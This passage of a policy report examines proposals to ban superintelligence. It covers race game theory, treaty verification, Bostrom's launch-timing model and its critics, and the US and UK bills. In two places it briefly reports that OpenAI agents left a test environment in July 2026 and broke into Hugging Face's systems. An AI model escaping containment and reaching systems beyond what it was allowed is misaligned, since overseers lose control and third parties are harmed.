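| Pauses | Races | 18.2 | −43.1 | −104.4 |
| Races | Races | 42.5 | −32.5 | −107.5 |

If a loss of control is no worse than coming second, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A country that races scores 69.5 instead of 50 if its rival pauses, and 42.5 instead of 18.2 if its rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and score 42.5 each, although they would score 50 each if both paused.

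At −500, an uncontrolled system does its builder serious harm, and a country does best to pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call this a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable once each side expects the other to go along. At −1,000, pausing is slightly better even if the rival races, because racing would add to a danger the country already faces.

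By the same formulas, mutual restraint between equal countries becomes stable when a loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Pausing alone becomes worthwhile when it is about 8.9 times as bad. A government that took extinction seriously would put the ratio well above both thresholds, while one that saw AI as an ordinary arms race would put it below both.

The country in the lead also has less incentive to race. If it would win 73 per cent of the time when both countries made the same choice, it would prefer to match a rival's pause once a loss of control was only 0.4 times as bad as victory was good. For the country behind, a loss of control would have to be 2.8 times as bad as victory was good. If the United States is far ahead, as Trump believes, it therefore has less reason to race than China does.

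The model assumes that countries that pause still build superintelligence eventually, and do so safely, which is why both can pause and still score 50. This assumption favors a ban. A government that expected the conditions for lifting the ban never to be met would value a pause less. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are becoming more worried about losing control, but much of their evidence, such as the founding of AI safety institutes, is from 2023 and 2024. The Trump administration has since removed "safety" from the American institute's name.

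### China and the United Nations

Tegmark thinks people in Washington confuse two races with China. One is for economic and military strength, which a country can win with powerful tools it controls. The other is to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody can control, which he calls a suicide race. He expects the Chinese Communist Party to forbid anything that might overthrow it. As evidence, he repeats Elon Musk's story of telling senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would end up running the country. The officials reportedly looked dismayed, and China issued its first AI regulations within about a month. The account is second-hand, and the regulations could well have been in preparation already.

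China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control. The next month, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the 2025 statement, says that Xi Jinping personally asked for an agreement with President Biden to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. These positions are compatible with a ban on uncontrollable AI, but none of them commits China to give up superintelligence.

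The United Nations discussed the subject intensively in the week of Trump's speech, but none of the statements below amounts to a prohibition. According to Aguirre, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway backed a declaration on 21 September 2026 that people must keep control of AI. This is probably the call for control of frontier AI that Finland published that day. The next day, in his farewell address to world leaders, António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI. On 23 September Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that countries should cooperate, test models to common standards and disclose incidents better.

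Xi was in Washington on a state visit that week. Bernie Sanders urged Trump to agree on limits with Xi, including a ban on superintelligence, and Congressman Ro Khanna asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Some in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. Sanders and Greg Casar would start with the United States and require their proposed AI department to seek international agreements.

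### Whether countries could check on each other

A treaty could get states in a trust dilemma to cooperate if each side could see that the other was complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides verification into three tasks: finding the computers used for AI, checking that known computers are not running a large training job, and confirming that reported test results are genuine. The second task depends on the first, since inspectors cannot check a data centre they do not know about.

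Researchers have suggested many ways to check whether countries are complying with an international AI agreement. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, found little research on the practical details or on how to combine the methods without creating new weaknesses. Countries also have good reason to resist inspections, which may expose military secrets as well as cheating. Verification is therefore a plausible research programme, but governments cannot yet rely on it.

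Even good inspections may work for only a limited time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, not six. The follower initially gets about 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and it would gain less from them as the gap closed. The leader could therefore stop without immediately losing its position.

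The danger in a mutual pause is that the trailing country secretly resumes development. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months even while both countries comply. The trailing country would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months if it cheated after two years, so the other country would have less time to notice and respond. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth.

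Gan finds that halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries also did verified safety research during the pause, cooperation would last 25.5 months. These numbers depend on assumptions about national interests and leave out the security risks of inspections, so they are not forecasts. They illustrate how cooperation can break down as computing power grows, which is a serious problem for a ban that must last until scientists agree. To prevent this, countries would probably have to limit the supply of AI chips as well as inspect how people use them.

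### What waiting would cost

Even a ban that every country obeyed would have a price:

1. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes.
2. A safe superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths and greatly improve life for the survivors.
3. Each year of delay therefore costs about 62 million people the chance of a much longer life.
4. A ban is justified only if the risk it removes is worth more than this loss.

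Bostrom develops this argument by comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would increase average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 years is slightly more than 40.

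The choice between now and never is artificial, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best waiting time in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The annual death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it.

If the risk is 50 per cent today and falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105. The expression in square brackets is then 2.68 and its natural logarithm 0.987, so the best wait is 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to 19 per cent. Another year of research would reduce it by about two more percentage points. That gain is about equal to the loss from waiting, because about 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year and each of them would lose an 81 per cent chance of a very long life.

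The table uses Bostrom's formula for average remaining life to compare this wait with some others.

| Wait before launch | Risk at launch | People alive today who die first | Average years of life left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | None | 700 |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 21% | 910 |
| 20 years | 6% | 39% | 813 |
| 37 years | 1% | 60% | 572 |
| For ever | None | Everyone | 40 |

On these assumptions, a ban that lasted until the risk was 1 per cent would leave people worse off on average than an immediate launch with an even chance of killing everyone. But the model gives more support to a ban if the starting risk is higher. Tegmark told Ball that he would much rather get superintelligence safely in 20 years than race to build it in three. If the risk today were 90 per cent, as he believes, and also fell by a tenth each year, the best wait would be 15 years. Waiting 20 years would be only slightly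 worse, giving an average of 772 years instead of 796, while launching at once would give 140.

Adjusting for time preference and quality of life changes the answer less than one might expect. In the case that starts from 50 per cent, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a wait of 11.3 years if people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, and 6.7 years if life after superintelligence is also twice as good. The answer depends much more on whether superintelligence cures ageing. If it raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the formula would give a wait of more than 19 years.

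The best launch date also varies from person to person. Someone with eight years left to live would do best with an immediate launch, even at a 50 per cent risk, while someone with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and thinks giving priority to the old, sick and poor would favour an earlier launch. The conflict would also make it harder to reach strong public agreement on when to lift a ban.

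### Criticism of Bostrom's calculation

The calculation counts only people alive now. This is a large omission, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, while a delay of a few decades would do those generations very little harm. Bostrom states the restriction openly and leaves the interests of future people for later work. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who was influenced by Bostrom's earlier writing on humanity's long-term future, argues in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, when politicians and AI companies may act on it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* similarly objected that the conclusions depend on unusual assumptions that few readers would notice.

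Häggström also doubts that most people want what the model maximises. Few would accept even a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom does test a preference that gives less weight to each extra year, which lengthens the wait in the 50 per cent case from 6.7 years to 8.4. But people may also care about their children, their country or the survival of humanity, which a formula for their own lifespan cannot capture. The surgery comparison has the same weakness, since a patient chooses the operation and risks only their own life. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which is close to the 2025 statement's second condition, public support.

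Supporters of a ban can also dispute how much people would lose by waiting. The prohibition would allow specialised AI, and Tegmark expects such tools to bring new drugs and safer cars without superintelligence. Bostrom concedes that effective anti-ageing treatment from another source would justify a much longer wait, perhaps 50 years. Ball fears overregulation, and the losses from a ban would grow quickly if regulators also blocked these useful tools. Nobody knows how much of the hoped-for medical progress would need a system that surpasses people at everything.

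*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that if safety research makes no progress during a pause, the pause only prolongs people's exposure to the dangers of existing systems. Bostrom adds that if chips and algorithms kept improving during a ban, lifting it could release a sudden and more dangerous burst of progress. A ban would therefore need to come with much more money for safety research and with limits on those chips and algorithms.

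Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest during the pause, because researchers could study the actual system and get its help. The 2025 statement would instead prevent anyone from building a superintelligence to study. Bostrom is probably right that researchers would learn more from the real system than from its weaker predecessors. But his plan works only if they can contain the system while they study it, and in 2026 OpenAI failed to contain much less capable models.

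## How companies, governments and legislators responded

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Legislators in the United States and Britain cited the incident in September when they proposed to outlaw superintelligence, almost a year after the 2025 statement had attracted wide attention. By early December 2026, no country had enacted such a ban.

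### The launch in October 2025

A broad range of news outlets covered the statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Bloomberg Law summarised the demand as a ban until there was scientific consensus on safety, leaving out the requirement for public support.

Max Tegmark was pleased with the attention. He told the Associated Press that the argument had until then mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds". He had written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers but did not expect them to sign, O'Brien (2025) reports in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*. He said he felt for them because they were stuck in a "race to the bottom". He wanted to stigmatise that race until the US government "just steps in", so the companies' refusal did not set his plan back much.

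O'Brien quotes no reply from Google, OpenAI or Meta, the companies he describes as the letter's targets. He also raises the suspicion that talk of superintelligence helps sell AI. Mathematicians had recently ridiculed an OpenAI researcher for announcing that ChatGPT had solved open problems, when it had only found existing solutions online. That was a fair reason for doubt in October 2025, but it is much weaker now because AI systems have solved famous open problems in the year since.

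No frontier company endorsed the statement, and their plans did not visibly change. Microsoft announced its superintelligence team two weeks after the statement. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a new edition of its AI Safety Index, in which a panel of reviewers grades companies on safety. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds. The panel called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

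The institute campaigns against these companies' main goal, so its grades deserve some caution, but anyone can compare the companies' old promises with their new ones. When company leaders began calling for slower development that autumn, they proposed waiting periods and capability limits, but none adopted the statement's two conditions.

The White House was hostile from the start. Its staff had been trying to reduce limits on AI development. The organisers had recruited Bannon and Glenn Beck partly to reach President Trump's supporters. The adviser Sriram Krishnan called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. He then asked its supporters questions, and *AI #140*, a survey of that week's AI news, concedes that some of them were the right ones.

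Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, signed the statement. His accompanying comment, which Mowshowitz reproduces, was milder than the statement itself. He asked developers and policymakers to "consider the potential danger" of superintelligence and did not mention a prohibition.

### A quotation in a bill about data centres

On 25 March 2026, five months after the statement's launch, Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026; S. 4214) in the US Senate, which referred the bill to its commerce committee. Its findings, the section explaining why Congress should act, quote the statement's call for a prohibition, including both conditions. They attribute the call to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and "other technology leaders", and do not mention the institute or the clergy, soldiers and singers who also signed.

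The quotation is the last of six items on calls for regulation or a pause. The others come from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and the 2023 pause letter, which is quoted at much greater length. According to the findings, Hassabis said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had also stopped, and Amodei said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

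The bill's findings impose no duties, and its other provisions are quite different from what the statement asks for. They would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress had passed laws meeting a long list of demands and one of those laws expressly ended the halt. Among other things, the laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the gains, and prevent new data centres from raising household electricity bills.

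Two of the demands slightly resemble the statement's conditions. Federal reviewers would check that products were "safe and effective", and communities could refuse a data centre nearby. But the reviewers would not need a scientific consensus, and residents would be voting on the data centre, not on superintelligence. The moratorium would block a new data centre even if it ran an ordinary chatbot, but would not stop a company from attempting superintelligence on the computers it already had.

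To address the worry that other countries would race ahead, Sanders's bill would prohibit exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws. It could not restrict chips that were already abroad or that foreign companies made without American parts.

The Data Center Coalition, an industry trade group, responded by warning of lost jobs, lower local tax revenue and less internet capacity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. These objections had little to do with superintelligence.

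### Who backed the Sanders–Casar bill

When Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, Axios described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. That is accurate if "outright" means permanent, since Beyer had already signed a call for a conditional ban.

The sponsors published endorsements from several current employees of the companies. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and that people should not take that gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the most likely result of the current course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

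Scholz was speaking for himself, not his employer. He said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which fits a conditional prohibition at least as well as the bill's permanent one. Far more employees, over 1,200, had signed "Pacing the Frontier" within a day of its publication, though that letter asked for much less.

Outside the industry, the environmental group Food & Water Watch started a petition, *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Other groups were more cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Earlier that month he had urged Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable deal on AI, so he was not objecting to strong measures in general. Gary Marcus opposed the bill outright.

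Progressives wanted Congress and potential Democratic candidates for president in 2028 to make the ban a priority, as Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. Some likely candidates were already pursuing regulation instead. Fortune reports that in the same few days, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered faster implementation of a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

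Fortune gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. That month, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members had passed some form of AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026)).

The bill's sponsors are Sanders, a democratic socialist, and the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, so Republicans may reject it because their opponents support it. Dean Ball had warned about this kind of reaction, known as negative polarisation, in October 2025. Still, the issue does not divide the parties neatly. A week before introducing the bill, Sanders spoke at a Washington conference on AI that Bannon also attended.

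### After the midterm elections

On 3 November Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate. The next day Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, called for a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence, all on "day 1" of the new Congress. Voters had also rejected data centres in most local ballots on the subject, but those results are poor evidence of support for a ban. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* points out that much of the opposition came from worries about electricity bills and noise.

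The election improved the bill's chances of getting a hearing more than its chances of becoming law. Pending bills lapse when a new Congress convenes in January, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the sponsors would need many Republican votes, and they would first have to persuade Democrats who prefer regulation to a ban.

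Several members of Congress and their allies have turned to a narrower target, AI that builds better AI. On 29 September Representative Ro Khanna announced a broad AI bill that would include a temporary ban on "recursive AI", citing a risk of "civilizational extinction" (Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026)). In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement, but he does not appear to have introduced one by early December.

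The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, proposed by Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, would direct federal officials only to track AI's ability to improve itself. Harrigan said the aim was for the government to understand this ability "before the technology outruns our ability to measure it" (Rep. Whitesides's office). *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, proposes a committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research.

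These ideas could work as stages, since a government that wanted to stop recursive self-improvement would first have to be able to detect it. They could also become substitutes if members who vote for monitoring feel they have done enough. The monitoring bill has a Republican co-sponsor, which makes it much easier to pass than anything Sanders has proposed.

In December, lawmakers previewed their plans for the new Congress, and some had formed a bipartisan caucus on AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that bills on subjects from copyright to emergency shutdown were still pending. Sanders had declared AI a national emergency and again called for a pause and a ban. He told CNN that senators were "beginning to wake up" but questioned whether they would do so fast enough.

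### The British government's refusal

British supporters of a ban started from a better position, because the governing Labour Party had promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models in its 2024 manifesto. In December 2025, a Labour parliamentarian complained in the LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* that the government had still not introduced a bill. The parliamentarian had recently signed an open letter for an international prohibition, probably the 2025 statement. The article proposed making it illegal to pursue superintelligence, with the AI Security Institute as regulator.

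Alex Sobel took up the same cause in September 2026 with a bill that ControlAI wrote. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads ControlAI's campaign in Parliament, says in Ahmed (2026), *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that she could not believe how far down the news she had to scroll in July to find reports of the OpenAI incident. Sobel made the incident central to his argument in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. He also quoted Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, who thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet.

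The government declined to support the bill. On 8 September, the day Sobel was due to present it, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers did not consider a ban the "right approach" but were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. Sobel's "kill switch" amendment on data centres is also narrower than a ban, and he has asked the House of Lords to take it forward, but it is unclear whether ministers have this power in mind.

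The bill is very unlikely to pass without the government's help. Of the more than 125 supporters on ControlAI's list, only about 46 sat in the House of Commons in May, roughly 7 per cent of its members, and they had endorsed regulation rather than a ban. When Ahmed asked what success would look like, even Berger named investment in Britain's own AI industry, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and "guardrails".

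Sobel accepts that his bill may not produce an international agreement, but thinks it will force ministers to confront the danger. He wants them to put AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

### How much of this the statement caused

Only the data centre bill is known to quote the statement. For the other measures, the best evidence of any link to it is the sponsors' stated reasons and when they began work.

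| Measure | Link to the 2025 statement | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre bill, March 2026 | Quotes it in the findings | Jobs, electricity bills, the environment and other warnings about AI |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | Repeats both conditions; many of the same signatories; the institute promotes it | Children's safety, work and companies' accountability |
| British bill, September 2026 | Sobel does not cite it in his article | ControlAI's campaign, which began in December 2024; the July incident |
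| US ban, September 2026 | Absent from the announcement, though Sanders had quoted it in March | The July incident; companies' promises to stop |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, 2026 | None known | "Pacing the Frontier" |

The July incident cannot explain everything either, since Sanders was already trying to halt data centres in March and ControlAI had a draft of the British bill by May. Casar seems to have started supporting the ban later. On 12 August, weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, he was promoting an AI agenda that stressed privacy and limits on surveillance (Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* (2026)). Three weeks later he and Sanders announced the ban. The incident probably gave them a vivid argument and a good time to make it.

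The contents of the US ban are evidence that the statement did not strongly influence it. Sanders quoted the statement's two conditions in March, but the permanent ban he proposed in September includes neither. If he took anything from the statement, it was the general idea of a prohibition and the reassurance that famous scientists supported one.

The statement may have considerable political value. Tegmark wanted to make the race to superintelligence disreputable, and a senator can more easily propose a ban when Nobel laureates and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs have already asked for one. But this kind of influence is hard to trace, and two of the most capable campaigns for a ban began before the statement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was calling for a treaty a month before the statement appeared, and ControlAI had by then been lobbying British parliamentarians for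 ten months.
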